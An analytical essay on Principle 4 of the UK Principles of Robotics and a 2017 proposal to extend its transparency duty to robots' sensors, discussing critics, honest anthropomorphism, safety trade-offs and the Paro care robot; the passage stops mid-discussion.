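# Transparency by design for robots: the proposal to amend the UK Principles of Robotics

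## The UK Principles of Robotics and how Principle 4 was worded

The Principles of Robotics are five ethical rules for people who design, sell and use robots. A group of academics and industry experts, most of them based in Britain, drafted the rules in September 2010 at a retreat run by two public research funders, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) and the Arts and Humanities Research Council (AHRC). EPSRC published the rules on its website in 2011, and Boden, Bryson and twelve colleagues (2017) published them in *Connection Science* under the title *Principles of robotics*. Under Principle 4, which concerns deception, designers should not build robots that deceive and exploit vulnerable users, and a robot's "machine nature should be transparent".

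A robot is a physical machine that senses its surroundings and acts on them, at least part of the time without a person steering it. The Principles do not define the term, and a legal commentary, *Reflections on the EPSRC principles of robotics*, traces several of their weaknesses to that gap. The closest thing to a definition from inside the group is in a blog post by Lilian Edwards, a lawyer who helped write the Principles, from the week of the retreat. In *Edwards' Three Laws for Roboticists*, Edwards (2010) distinguished robots from ordinary machines and software by their mobility or autonomy, their capacity to learn, and their growing capacity to "deceive the unwary" into thinking them alive. At least one author therefore counted deception among the reasons robots needed their own rules.

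Principle 4 requires machine-nature transparency, which means making clear that a robot is a manufactured machine without feelings or needs. Sensor transparency means making clear what a robot can sense, in which directions and when. Edwards and a fellow lawyer, Burkhard Schafer, later proposed adding sensor transparency to the rule in *I Spy, with my Little Sensor* (Schafer and Edwards, 2017). They called for "transparency by design", which means building a robot's hardware and software so that people can tell what it is, what it senses and what it does without relying on documents alone. A robot can have one kind of transparency without the other. For example, a toy dog with visible screws and a printed notice that it is a machine would satisfy Principle 4 but could still hide a microphone.

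### The 2010 retreat

Research Councils UK (RCUK), the councils' umbrella body, gave the retreat's official purpose in its *Robotics and Autonomous Systems Timeline* (2013) as getting researchers to think more broadly about the ethical and social effects of their work. Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist at the University of Bath who also co-wrote the principles, recalls in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics* (2016) that EPSRC, or somebody above it, feared that the British public would reject robots as it had rejected genetically modified food. She says the organisers described this to the participants as a severe threat to the economy. This is one participant's memory from more than five years later, but Bryson checked it with other authors, and Edwards's 2010 post includes the same worry about a backlash like the one over GM crops.

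By Bryson's account, the councils gave the group little guidance and did not require it to produce rules or anything else. The academics wanted something to show for their time, and they spent much of the last day writing.

Edwards had scribbled three "laws for roboticists" on the back of an envelope. A small subgroup that included Bryson and Alan Winfield, a roboticist at the University of the West of England, then worked on them and added two more. One was on transparency and became Principle 4. The other was on attribution, meaning that people should be able to find out who is responsible for a robot.

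The subject of deception also came from the participants rather than their hosts. Bryson recalls that the government wanted to shift the press's attention from fear of robots to their safety. The participants also insisted that robots are not responsible parties in law and that nobody should mislead users about what robots can do. Bryson describes "striking unanimity" among the academics that the greatest moral hazard lay in the charisma of robots and in people's eagerness to see themselves in machines. Companies and governments could exploit that confusion. She adds that the council staff knew this emphasis would anger some of the researchers they funded.

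The three envelope laws were meant to correct Isaac Asimov's. In Asimov's stories, from 1942 onwards, a robot may not harm people or stand by while they come to harm; it must obey human orders, unless they conflict with the first law; and it must protect itself, unless this conflicts with the other two. Boden and colleagues give several reasons for not using these laws in real life. Asimov wrote them as fictional devices, and his plots depend on their loopholes. No robot can know all the ways a person might come to harm. Most importantly, in their view, Asimov's laws bind the robot as if it were a person, when the humans who design and use robots must be "the actual subjects of any law".

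Edwards also argued that robots could not understand commands in natural language and would not do so in the foreseeable future. That argument looks weaker now that robots running on language models take instructions in plain English, but the argument from responsibility does not depend on it. If a talking doll leads a child to believe that it is lonely, somebody chose to build it that way, and a rule against deception has to apply to that person.

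### The five rules

The authors wrote each rule twice, once in a "semi-legal" form and once in looser language for the general public, and attached a commentary. In paraphrase, the semi-legal versions run as follows:

1. Robots are tools with many uses. Nobody should design them solely or mainly to kill or harm people, except for national security.
2. Responsibility lies with humans. They should design and operate robots to comply, as far as is practicable, with existing law and with fundamental rights, including privacy.
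3. Robots are products, and their makers should use design processes that assure safety and security.
4. Robots are manufactured artefacts. Designers should not use deception to exploit vulnerable users, and should make the machine nature of robots transparent.
5. Every robot should have a person with legal responsibility for it, whom others can identify.

The commentary on Principle 2 discusses a robot that watches a vulnerable person around the clock and sends the data to a hospital. According to the commentary, the medical benefit has to be weighed against that person's privacy and right to refuse treatment, and designers might help by adding off-switches and limiting how long anyone keeps the data. Principle 2 therefore covers what a robot records, leaving Principle 4 to cover what people believe about the robot.

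Bryson comes close to connecting the two rules. She writes that people may take a robot for a pet or a trusted member of the family and forget for a while that it can perfectly relay whatever it perceives. On that view, a false belief about what the robot is leads directly to a loss of privacy. The group did not write this connection into either rule.

### Two wordings of Principle 4

Both versions of Principle 4 open by describing robots as manufactured artefacts. In the semi-legal version, robots "should not be designed in a deceptive way to exploit vulnerable users ...". In the version for the general public, "the illusion of emotions and intent should not be used to exploit vulnerable users".

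The public version of Principle 4 omits the duty of transparency, so a maker may give a robot every appearance of feeling, provided that nobody uses it to exploit a vulnerable person. But the public version is much more exact about the false belief in question. A toy maker can recognise "emotions and intent" in a product, whereas "machine nature", the term in the other version, could mean that the robot has no feelings, that it was built in a factory, or how it works inside.

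The verbs also differ, which puts different people under a duty. The semi-legal version is about how people *design* robots, while the public version is about how people *use* an illusion, which would cover a seller or a dishonest carer who had no part in the design. The commentary doesn't explain this difference. Writing about safety and responsibility in *EPSRC principles of robotics*, the philosopher Paula Boddington (2017) suggested that the Principles might need to separate the ethics of design from the ethics of use, and her point applies at least as well to Principle 4.

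Both versions refer only to "vulnerable users", and neither defines the term. Winfield (2011) gave examples in *Revisiting Asimov*, after a reader of his blog pointed out that the owner of a robot pet might not want transparency. He agreed that some adults want the fullest possible illusion, and thought this was almost certainly the case with sex robots. But he said the group was much more concerned about children or people with cognitive impairments, who may be less able to tell an illusion from a real pet or person. He mentioned the "Tamagotchi effect", named after the Japanese pocket toy whose electronic pet needed constant feeding and to which many children became attached.

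This group excludes competent adults and visitors who never use the robot. In the semi-legal version, the word "instead" presents transparency as the alternative to exploiting the vulnerable, and a manufacturer's lawyer would surely read it that way. The second half of that version could also be read as a duty towards everybody, since it names no beneficiary.

### Lifting the curtain

The commentary's main example is a robot toy. Boden and colleagues write that such toys may give pleasure, comfort and even some companionship to people who cannot keep a pet because of their home, their health, or a lack of time or money. But once the owner is fond of the toy, its manufacturer could claim that it has needs or desires, and the owner or the family would pay to satisfy them. The harm is financial, and it can occur even if nobody mistakes the toy for an animal, because an owner may know it is a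 manufactured product and still pay to keep it "happy".

The authors call it permissible, and sometimes even desirable, for a robot to give an impression of real intelligence, but they want to guarantee a way to "lift the curtain". The metaphor comes from *The Wizard of Oz*, in which the wizard turns out to be an ordinary man working a machine behind a curtain. Owners, and other people who deal with the robot, should have some means of discovering its real nature and "perhaps what it was really manufactured to do".

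This goes further than either wording of the rule by including people who merely interact with a robot, vulnerable or not. A robot's manufactured purpose could well include watching and recording, so the commentary already has some room for sensors, although the authors do not mention them here and hedge the point with "perhaps".

On how to lift the curtain in practice, the authors ask whether all robots should carry visible bar-codes or something similar, and whether the owner, such as a parent who has bought a robot for a child, should always be able to look up its functions in a database or register. In their commentary on Principle 5, they suggest a searchable online licence for every robot, naming its maker and the person responsible for it, and note that this licence could also hold the details for Principle 4. Their model was the British car register, in which every vehicle has a registered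 keeper; they point out that dogs and cats have no such register. The idea of a robot register reappeared in Robohub's *Why we need a robot registry* (2020), which draws its "Five Laws of Robotics" from the Principles.

A register is a weak protection for the people Winfield had in mind because it helps only those who already suspect there is something to look up. Small children and people with dementia are among the least likely to scan a bar-code. A register might help their families, which is useful when the harm is an unfair bill. But bar-codes and registers fall short of transparency by design because they disclose information only on request and leave the robot's appearance and behaviour unchanged.

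The authors seem to have known they had not solved this. They describe Principle 4 as the hardest of the five to express clearly, report long debates over its phrasing, and concede that achieving it in practice would need more thought.

The group also had doubts about openness in general. Besides the five rules, it issued seven "high-level messages", aimed mainly at researchers, and in the sixth it asked whether there are limits to what should be openly available. Several of the others concern the field's reputation: bad practice hurts everybody, roboticists should address obvious public worries, and they should contact journalists who publish errors. This concern fits Bryson's account of why the councils held the retreat. In the remaining messages, the group affirmed the benefits of robots, committed roboticists to the best standards of practice, and recommended working with social scientists,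 lawyers, philosophers and artists.

That question came out of a discussion of open-source software. The authors favoured open source but wondered what would happen when "script kiddies", unskilled hackers who run other people's tools, got hold of machines that can act in the physical world. They left this unresolved and asked for help with it. Telling an owner that a robot has no feelings is very different from publishing its source code, so the problem hardly arises under Principle 4 as written. It becomes harder to avoid once transparency covers how a robot works and what it senses, because an attacker can use that information too.

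### Bryson's defence and Müller's criticism

According to Bryson, the first three principles give robots the same legal status as other products, and the last two, including Principle 4, make that status clear to users. The aim is to stop people from overinvesting in their machines, as when an owner hires a house-sitter so that the robot will not be lonely. The journal version, Bryson (2017), published under the same title, says more broadly that nobody should deceive users about robots' "capacities or moral status", which covers more than their machine nature. If Bryson, who helped write the rule, reads it that way, extending it to sensors is a smaller change than its wording alone suggests.

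Bryson answers two objections. The first comes from roboticists who say that their applications need deception, such as a companion robot that relieves depression by making people feel less lonely. Bryson replies that nobody has established this empirically. People become emotionally engaged with fictional characters and with objects that plainly have no mind, so engagement probably does not require deception. If experiments showed that it did, people could then debate the costs and benefits. She seems right about the burden of proof, but the comparison with fiction is weaker for the users whom Principle 4 protects. Readers of a novel know that its characters are invented, but someone with advanced dementia may not be able to keep in mind that a robot is a machine.

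The other objection is that the rule denies robots the chance to be more than ordinary machines. Bryson replies that an AI system is by definition an artefact, whatever else it may be. If a future system did change what it means to be a machine, its makers could comply with Principle 4 by communicating its altered nature.

The philosopher Vincent Müller agrees with the general direction of the Principles but thinks they mix legal and ethical rules. In *Legal vs. ethical obligations*, Müller (2017) points out that an act can be legal but unethical, or ethical but illegal, so a list of things that people "should" do ought to specify whether each obligation is legal or ethical. He thinks that mixing the two may lead readers to believe they have a choice about duties that the law already enforces. Under Principle 2, for example, designers should comply with the law "as far as is practicable",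 which is not normally a defence in court. In his view, the drafters also ask for too little, because they fail to set out ethical demands that go beyond existing law. Müller would have them first state the legal position in a given jurisdiction and then add whatever else they want.

He wrote that the duty not to deceive in Principle 4 is usually moral, but is already legal where money is involved, as in selling a product. He took "machine nature" to mean that nobody should present a robot as something else, such as a living being. No law required that at the time, and he expected such cases to be rare given the state of robot hardware. He was also unsure why Principle 4 was about this form of deception in particular.

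Müller's point about rarity overlooks the commentary's own example, in which the owner knows that the toy is a toy but has a false belief about its needs. However, Müller was reading the rule as written, and the rule does not mention needs. His last point is more damaging, because the text does not explain why a false belief about a robot's nature should matter more than a false belief about its camera.

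Edwards had conceded part of the legal criticism in 2010. When a reader of her post objected that existing law could handle all of this, she agreed that the rules contained nothing new in law, except "a little" in the two additions, on transparency and attribution. The purpose was to give designers and users a blueprint and, above all, to reassure the public. She was happy for people to call the rules a charter or a code of conduct. That is a fair answer for a document meant to start a discussion, but it is less satisfactory for a manufacturer who wants to know what Principle 4 adds to the ordinary law on misleading customers.

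### Legal status and revision

The Principles are not law, so a manufacturer does not break a legal rule just by ignoring Principle 4. Boden and colleagues say they did not intend "hard-and-fast laws". Bryson (2016) argued on her blog that anything that guides action is policy, so the Principles are policy to the extent that governments, reviewers and companies treat them as necessary guidelines. One success she could cite was the British standard BS 8611, a 2016 guide to ethical robot design that lists deception as a hazard. Dedicated binding rules have been slower to arrive. Loughborough University's *Clearer rules needed to keep home care robots safe, ethical and effective*, which summarises a July 2025 report, found no clear UK framework for care robots in people's homes.

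The wording was also meant to be provisional, but the 2017 journal text differs from the 2011 text only in minor corrections of grammar and consistency. In May 2011, Winfield called the wording a "first draft" and a "negotiated compromise", and said he was not fully happy with some details. By then the group had sent the draft round the UK robotics community and presented it at a European forum in Sweden, and EPSRC was collecting comments. The introduction described the rules as a "living document".

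Bryson argues that a policy document should be harder to change than it was to create, because it should work as a rudder and prevent dithering. She accepts that there must be some way to update it, as there is for national constitutions, but she would replace the Principles only with something in which government and experts had invested at least as much. The University of Oxford's *Principles of Robotics* page takes nearly the opposite view, that in a field that moves this fast a code of ethics must always stay open to debate, and that this may matter even more than getting the code right. Bryson's argument would be stronger if the Principles had gone through their planned revision. By her own account, the authors wrote much of the text in a day, and she knew of none who was entirely enamoured of the result.

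In April 2016 the Society for the Study of Artificial Intelligence and Simulation of Behaviour (AISB), a British learned society, made the one organised attempt to change the Principles, holding a workshop in Sheffield to re-evaluate them. Prescott and Szollosy (2017), in *Ethical Principles of Robotics*, report that the participants voted on fourteen amendments, additions or reflections and adopted nine by majority, although the paper's breakdown accounts for only seven majorities. The participants agreed unanimously that the Principles should be amended through "a thorough and inclusive process". However, their vote could not change the text, which belonged to a research council.

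Neither council appears to have revised Principle 4 since 2017. Robohub's *An updated round up of ethical principles of robotics and AI* (2019) lists it in its original wording. Bryson mentioned no newer British version in 2023, when she replied to a doctoral student who had written to her about sets of AI principles, and recommended those the OECD had adopted in 2019. Schafer and Edwards's amendment, which came out of the Sheffield workshop, is still a proposal.

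## The 2017 proposal to add sensors to Principle 4

Schafer and Edwards accept that misleading vulnerable people about a robot's nature is a serious ethical problem, but they argue that misleading people about its sensors affects more of the public, does more harm and is harder for designers to avoid consistently. Their argument starts from the ordinary ways people keep things to themselves.

### Cheap privacy

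People draw curtains, grow hedges and learn when to whisper so that others can't see or hear them, and hunters used to wash off their scent in a stream. Such measures take little money or effort, and they protect more than personal secrets. Schafer and Edwards suggest that in early societies, knowing where the best fruit grew probably mattered more than privacy. Schoolchildren still build a wall of books around an exam paper so that nobody can copy it. These measures also let people share things selectively, for example by whispering to one person so that others can't hear.

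People can protect their privacy only if they know what an observer can sense. A garden wall works against neighbours because they see only visible light, which brick blocks. Schafer and Edwards compare the home robot to a Victorian servant. The master of the house knew what a butler could see and hear, and which customs and laws discouraged the butler from repeating it. He could probably trust the butler with dirty underwear, but perhaps not with a blood-drenched shirt. He might keep the noise down in the bedroom, but he had no reason to worry about body heat, which the butler could not sense.

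A robot may sense heat or smell and can follow people from room to room, and householders have to let it in for it to be useful. The American law professor Margot Kaminski had made a similar case in *Robots in the Home* (2015). She used the term "boundary management" for the way people control who has access to them by relying on walls, the discretion of those they trust and people's tendency to forget. Caine, Šabanović and Carter (2012), in *Older Adults Engage in Privacy Enhancing Behaviors*, found that older people do take such steps when cameras or robots monitor a home. Schulz, Herstad and Holone (2018), in *Privacy at Home*, treat a robot that sees through walls as one of the dilemmas facing old people who want to keep living at home.

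This part of the argument is sound, but knowing about a sensor helps people only if they can avoid it. They can step behind a robot that has a forward-facing camera, but that doesn't help if the robot detects heat in every direction. Schafer and Edwards partly address this problem. They write that when designers can choose between sensors, judgments of how intrusive each one is should take into account how easily people can avoid it. This is a rule about which sensors to fit, and it might do more for privacy than any amount of disclosure.

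### What robot eyes suggest

Schafer and Edwards argue that even when a robot is obviously a machine, people assume its sensors are in whatever looks like human eyes. People infer its line of sight from the direction of the eyes and assume that it sees only visible light. Many online clips show people "sneaking up" from behind on Asimo, Honda's humanoid robot. Asimo may be unable to see them, but they can't tell that from its eyes.

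The 2017 proposal includes the caveat that this claim "would benefit from stronger empirical backing". The research it cites is about eye contact and joint attention, in which two parties attend to the same object. That research supports the view that people treat robot eyes as eyes, but it doesn't establish whether people also undress, talk or hide documents according to where those eyes point.

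Some newer evidence supports Schafer and Edwards. *Indicating Robot Vision Capabilities with Augmented Reality* (2025) describes an earlier experiment by the same team, in which a robot had to convey that it could not hand over a cup because the cup was out of reach and out of view. Participants assumed that the robot had a human field of view, and they wanted an explanation they would not have needed if they had known how little it saw. The mistake wasted time but did not harm anyone's privacy, because the robot saw less than people thought. Schafer and Edwards describe the same assumption, which becomes a privacy problem when a robot sees more than a human would.

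People may also make the opposite mistake. *Robotic Vision for Human-Robot Interaction and Collaboration* (2023), a survey of the field, warns that people may assume a robot can see everything around it when its visual field is limited. They would then take too many precautions. The same survey says that people may credit robots with human-like perception, so both mistakes probably occur, depending on the robot and on what people already know about it. Schafer and Edwards's argument does not require everyone to make the same mistake, but a manufacturer has to know which false impression its own robot gives before it can correct it.

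### The modest amendment

Schafer and Edwards left Principle 4 as it was and proposed a second duty alongside it. Just as robots should not deceive vulnerable users about being machines, they should not "mislead users as to their sensory capacities". Designers should not unnecessarily give a robot forward-looking protrusions like a mammal's eyes if it senses infrared in all directions. Alternatively, they may indicate its real capacities another way, provided people near the robot can easily respond. Schafer and Edwards call this "only a modest amendment".

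The new duty drops the word "vulnerable", which makes sense because hidden sensors can mislead anybody. A professional roboticist is no better than a child at telling from an unfamiliar robot's casing whether it detects heat.

The verb also changes from "deceive" to "mislead", and Schafer and Edwards say they will treat deceitful and merely misleading designs alike. This fits the purpose of the rule, because a person who relies on a closed door loses the same privacy whether the designer meant to trick anyone or just thought big eyes looked friendly. But it makes compliance harder to judge. A maker cannot rely on good faith, so it has to find out what people believe when they look at the robot, and almost any design will mislead somebody. The word "unnecessarily" gives makers some room, but Schafer and Edwards do not say what would make misleading eyes necessary. The maker of a companion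 robot would surely argue that eyes are necessary because people use them to follow the robot's attention.

The 2017 proposal should have changed the word "user" in Principle 4 but did not. In ordinary English, the word does not cover bystanders, meaning people near a robot who neither own it nor chose to use it. Schafer and Edwards clearly mean to include them, since they write elsewhere about the rights of the general public. Any redraft of Principle 4 would have to mention bystanders explicitly, because they are the people least likely to have seen the manual.

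A larger ambiguity is how much the duty demands. For support, Schafer and Edwards cite guidance on body-worn cameras from the Information Commissioner, the UK's data protection regulator. The guidance recommends clear signs, for instance on the wearer's uniform, showing that the camera is recording and whether it also records sound. That is a duty to inform people, which goes further than a duty not to mislead them. A plain white box with a concealed camera has no false eyes and arguably misleads nobody, but people near it don't know about the camera. Schafer and Edwards start with the narrower duty and later write as if they had established the broader one, that robots should normally disclose what sensors they use and how they sense. Most of the difficulties in the rest of their paper come from the broader duty.

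### Honest and dishonest anthropomorphism

In the same year an American group working on privacy in the home arrived at almost the same rule. In *Averting Robot Eyes*, Kaminski, Rueben and colleagues (2017) proposed that human-like features, such as eyes, should not give a false idea of what a robot can do, a principle they called "honest anthropomorphism". They sorted the privacy problems of home robots into three types. Data privacy problems concern the information a robot collects, boundary management problems concern people's control over who can observe them, and social or relational problems arise because people respond to robots socially. The group also proposed four other design principles. Robots should collect as little data as possible, their makers should specify the purposes of collection, nobody should use the data for anything else, and people should get continuing feedback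 from the robot and a part in deciding what it does.

In *Robot Betrayal* (2020), the legal philosopher John Danaher retells the group's main illustration. In his account, a social robot appears to look away from someone while a hidden video camera keeps recording.

Schafer and Edwards's amendment would forbid that robot too, but the two rules differ in scope. Honest anthropomorphism applies only to human-like features, so it does not cover a disc-shaped vacuum cleaner with a hidden microphone. A manufacturer could satisfy it by removing every human-like feature from a product without making the product's sensors any more transparent. But it does cover false ideas unrelated to sensors, such as the idea that a robot which speaks a few phrases can follow a conversation.

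In *Robot Eyes Wide Shut*, Leong and Selinger (2019) built on the American group's work by developing a taxonomy of the basic types of dishonest anthropomorphism and the harms each can cause. They drew on boundary management theory and philosophical work about prediction and perception. According to Danaher, they also relied on psychological studies in which human-like features automatically prompt people to think of a thing in human terms. People who think of a robot this way expect it to have human limits, so they do not guard against abilities such as infrared vision. Leong and Selinger want robots to signal clearly what they are doing and how they work differently from humans.

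Their account supports the weakest point of Schafer and Edwards's argument, because it explains how eyes could mislead someone who knows that the robot is a machine. But it also casts doubt on one of the two ways of complying with the amendment. If people react to eyes automatically, a printed notice about all-round infrared sensing may not undo the reaction. The designer would do better to remove the eyes, or to put the only camera inside them so that the robot actually stops recording a person when its eyes turn away.

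Danaher reports that Luisa Damiano and Paul Dumouchel deny that human-like cues are deceptive. In their view, such cues trigger immediate emotional reactions, which help people and robots to coordinate and do not require false beliefs. This is plausible for a robot's smile but much less so for averted eyes, because someone who gets undressed once the robot has turned its head is relying on a false belief about the camera.

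A more practical objection came up when Leong and Selinger presented a draft at a privacy law conference. *Block that metaphor* (Grossman, 2018), a column about the discussion, records a suggestion to focus on abuse instead of dishonesty. Laws against unfair and deceptive practices already exist, and all user design is about nudging people. A rule against abuse would have the merit of allowing harmless cartoon eyes. However, "abuse" suggests a bad purpose, or at least somebody taking advantage, so the rule would probably not cover a designer who carelessly puts friendly eyes on an all-round sensor. Schafer and Edwards dropped the requirement of intent in order to cover that designer.

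### Why a designer might hide the sensors

Openness about sensors can conflict with safety. In Schafer and Edwards's example, a self-driving robot slows down when its sensors detect that it might hit someone. Vandals who paint over the sensors make an accident more likely, and a designer can reduce that risk by hiding the sensors. But hidden sensors also prevent people from taking harmless and lawful steps to avoid being filmed. Principle 3, on safety, therefore supports hiding the sensors, while Principle 2, on privacy, and the amended Principle 4 support keeping them visible. Schafer and Edwards describe Principle 2 as the bridge between the other two, because it brings in existing law, and lawyers have long experience of balancing conflicting aims.

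People who mean no harm can also create danger. Some wear camouflage make-up to protect their privacy by preventing cameras from recognising their faces, but a robot may also find it harder to recognise them as human and could run into them. If a robot learns from the people around it, someone could deliberately teach it to behave dangerously. Schafer and Edwards wonder whether doing so would create liability or even fall under the Computer Misuse Act, the British law against hacking.

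How openly a designer should display the sensors therefore depends on what the designer may assume about other people. Schafer and Edwards set out three possible assumptions:

- People will respect an ethical or social duty not to manipulate what the robot senses or learns.
- People will respect only a narrower legal duty, not to interfere with the robot in ways that are foreseeably dangerous.
- People will not reliably cooperate at all, since not everyone obeys the law.

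Visible sensors are much less of a problem if the designer can count on the social duty, or at least the legal one. The proposal does not settle which assumption is right, and the answer probably depends on where the robot is used. A factory manager can train everyone who comes near the robot, but a robot on a pavement will be near untrained strangers, including some who are drunk.

It would be reckless to rely on people's cooperation when a machine is heavy enough to kill, but that does not justify hiding its sensors. Even if laws deter vandals, mud and snow can still cover a sensor, so a safe vehicle has to notice when one has stopped working and stop. A vandal who paints over a sensor on such a vehicle strands it, which is a nuisance and an expense for the owner but not a danger to pedestrians. Make-up and malicious teaching are harder to detect, but concealing a camera does little to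 prevent either, because neither depends on knowing exactly where the camera is. The paint example therefore makes the conflict between safety and transparency look more severe than it usually is.

### The exchange of duties

Schafer and Edwards respond to the conflict with what they call a quid pro quo. Makers build robots that openly display their sensory capacities. In return, people do not tamper with the sensors in ways that could foreseeably cause danger, which Schafer and Edwards call "gaslighting" a robot. People also let the robot have the information it needs to operate safely, even where privacy or copyright law would allow them to withhold it. In turn, whoever runs the robot handles the information fairly, by collecting the minimum, using it only for safe operation and then destroying it. If people's cooperation produces something valuable, they should share in the benefit.

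The authors hypothesize that people will interfere less with a robot's sensors once they have assurances about fair treatment, but they do not test this. It may well be true of people who object to being on camera, but the assurances would make no difference to a teenager who interferes out of boredom.

It is also unclear to whom people would owe these duties. The Principles treat robots as artefacts, and nobody owes a duty to an artefact. Schafer and Edwards reply that people can owe one another duties concerning property, such as a duty not to burn down a neighbour's barn. Misleading a robot is a less clear case. In UK law, a person who gives a stranger false directions normally breaches no duty, unless they have a special role such as doctor, lawyer or parent. Sending a lost child the wrong way seems different, and Schafer and Edwards ask whether a machine that is still learning resembles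 the child. The most important difference is that people take care with lost children for the children's own sake. Any duty not to mislead a robot must rest on the interests of its owner or of the people it could injure.

Bystanders can owe duties of non-interference that they never accepted. Rules against damaging property or endangering other people apply to people whether or not they have agreed to them. But these duties already exist whether or not a robot's sensors are visible, so makers cannot offer transparency in exchange for them.

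The duty to share information requires passers-by to give up legal protection so that somebody else's machine can work, and many of them will get nothing out of it. An exchange normally binds only those who agreed to it. Schafer and Edwards speak cautiously of "at the very least an ethical duty", and elsewhere of people who volunteer information out of civic duty. A designer cannot rely on voluntary sharing for safety. But if sharing is compulsory, the benefits people receive are compensation for something taken from them, and there is no reason to assume that they would have agreed to the exchange.

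Openness about sensors could also harm the people it is meant to help. Kaminski explains that in privacy cases, American courts sometimes hold that people who disclose something accept the risk that it will spread. A couple who embraced at a public fair, for example, could not complain when the press published a photograph of them. A court might apply the same reasoning to a household that knew its robot could record. Kaminski asks whether permission for a robot to be in a room is also permission for it to record there. Clearly marked sensors would make it easier for a manufacturer to argue that it is. The duty of fair handling would prevent this only if it covered everyone the robot records, regardless of what they knew or whether they cooperated. The operator's duty should therefore be unconditional rather than part of a bargain.

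### An art gallery and a factory

In the first of two cases that Schafer and Edwards discuss, a care robot guides its visually impaired owner around an art exhibition. To avoid the walls and other machines, it may have to make images of the exhibits and share them with other robots. The gallery's owner might use their property rights to forbid photography, or invoke copyright in the works. Some jurisdictions already permit copying for functional rather than expressive purposes, and this exception could cover the robot's own images. Schafer and Edwards think it may not cover images that several robots exchange, for example to avoid all heading for the same painting at once.

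Robots that depend on remote computers reach that point sooner. In *Consumer Cloud Robotics and the Fair Information Practice Principles*, Proia, Simshaw and Hauser (2015) describe robots that store data and do heavy computation on distant servers, where they can pool, share and reuse data. They expect such robots to have trouble complying with the Fair Information Practice Principles, rules from the 1970s on how organisations should collect, use, keep and delete personal information. If the gallery robot works this way, its images may leave the building even when it is the only robot there.

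Much of the conflict disappears if the designer follows Schafer and Edwards's advice to collect only what is necessary. A robot can avoid a wall using a map of distances, without an image of the painting. The map is not enough if the owner wants the robot to describe the pictures, but then the purpose is access to art rather than safety. The gallery should probably still agree, out of fairness to a disabled visitor who would otherwise miss the pictures. That is a better reason than a general duty to help robots.

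In the factory case, an industrial robot watches workers to learn how to move safely among them. It should not have an eye-like structure if it relies on sound and heat sensors elsewhere on its body. Workers who know what it senses can protect themselves when they feel the need, for instance by turning their backs on it during an unauthorised cigarette break. In return, they should let it observe them when safety requires it. This is a considerable concession, since they may have spent years perfecting their movements, and that skill makes them valuable to their employer.

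The employer must not use what the robot learns to replace the workers. Schafer and Edwards borrow the idea from medical research, where nobody should use a volunteer's data to raise that person's insurance premium, and where volunteers might get a discount on a drug they helped to develop. They also borrow "purpose limitation", the rule in data protection law that an organisation may use data only for the purpose for which it collected them. However, they doubt whether a worker's movements always count as personal data, and intellectual property law does not protect the movements either. They would still treat the robot's new knowledge as if it were a "derivative work", a work based on someone else's, and would ideally reward the workers if the robot sold well.

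The case shows that sensor transparency achieves little without limits on use. Workers may know exactly what the robot detects and still be unable to do anything about it, because they have to stand next to it all day. An employer can tell them about the heat sensor and then use it to catch smokers. The promise not to replace the workers would protect them far more, but it is also the one an employer has the strongest financial reason to break. A robot's manufacturer cannot make that promise on a customer's behalf. Schafer and Edwards concede that much of this is outside the developer's remit, though a developer could at least build the machine to delete movement data once it is no longer needed for safety.

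They also want people to be able to recognise a robot's output as machine-made. Where copyright law does not protect computer-generated works, a label might state that an algorithm produced the text after observing John and Jane Doe, and that readers are welcome to share it. The Does would be credited, though not as authors, and could use the text freely like everybody else. This duty is closer to the original Principle 4 than to the amendment, because people would learn that a machine made something but not what the machine can sense. Naming the Does also creates a privacy problem, because it reveals that a robot watched them at work. They might prefer to keep that private, so a fair scheme would need their permission first.

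### The amendment without the exchange

The case for not misleading people about sensors holds even without the rest of this scheme. People need accurate beliefs about an observer to protect themselves, including people who refuse to help the robot. If honesty were conditional on cooperation, a company could use vandalism in one neighbourhood to justify misleading everyone who lives there. Kaminski and colleagues included honest anthropomorphism in a set of design principles without making it conditional on good behaviour by the people in the home.

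The narrow duty also creates less of a safety problem than the broad one, because a designer can disclose what a robot can sense without disclosing where its sensors are. A notice that a delivery robot films in all directions and records sound gives passers-by the information they need, and it doesn't show vandals where to aim paint. This separation is harder when a sensor covers only one direction, because people need to know which way it points to step out of its view. The designer may then have to choose between bystanders' privacy and the sensor's protection.

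Schafer and Edwards suggest that, in such a case, society may need to discuss when it would be better to allow "clandestine gathering of (some) data" for the sake of safer machines. Read literally, that would let makers disregard the amendment entirely on safety grounds. A narrower exception would let makers hide a sensor's position if tampering posed a real danger, but would still require them to tell people that the sensor was there and what it could detect.

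## The Paro robot seal and the dispute over what counts as deception

Schafer and Edwards wanted their rule to cover careless designers as well as deceitful ones. People disagree about whether a careless designer deceives anybody, and a standard test case is Paro, a furry robot seal that care homes and hospitals use to comfort patients. The dispute continues, and in a review of the ethics of social robots, Boch and Thomas (2025) named deception as one of the three main controversies.

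### How Paro works

Takanori Shibata, a researcher at Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), began developing pet-like robots in 1993. In a 2007 article, he explained that many homes and hospitals could not keep animals because of allergies, bites, infections or the work involved. Paro was meant to replace pets at home and visiting animals in hospitals. Sensors in its whiskers and body respond to touch, light, sound, posture and temperature, and it learns names and actions. A heating system keeps it warm. It weighs 2.7 kg so that holding it feels like holding a baby or a pet, and its charger is shaped like a baby's dummy.

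Shibata's team chose a seal because they wanted a cute robot that people would not easily compare with the real animal. This suggests that they were not trying to pass Paro off as alive. But few people have handled a seal, so few can notice the differences that might help a confused person realise that Paro is a robot.

AIST's undated page *PARO, the Neurological Therapeutic Medical Robot* reports that 4,000 Paros are in use in more than 30 countries. It also describes how the robot's reaction to being hit depends on the patient's diagnosis. If a patient with dementia hits Paro, it shows no distress, because distress might upset the patient badly. If the patient has a developmental disorder, Paro shows that it dislikes being hit.

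Paro does not seem to break Principle 4's ban on exploiting vulnerable users when a care home uses it to calm a frightened resident, and Boden and colleagues accepted in their commentary that robot toys may give comfort. The principle's requirement that a robot's machine nature be transparent is harder to meet. Paro has a switch and needs charging, but a resident with advanced dementia may not realise from either that it is a machine, especially when the charger looks like a baby's dummy.

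### Whether deception requires intent

Tom Sorell, a philosopher who co-wrote the Principles, later became sceptical about how Principle 4 applies to care robots. In *Second thoughts about privacy, safety and deception*, Sorell and Draper (2017) thought part of the difficulty was that such robots may be meant to help people live by their own choices. Some people who use them would presumably choose the illusion.

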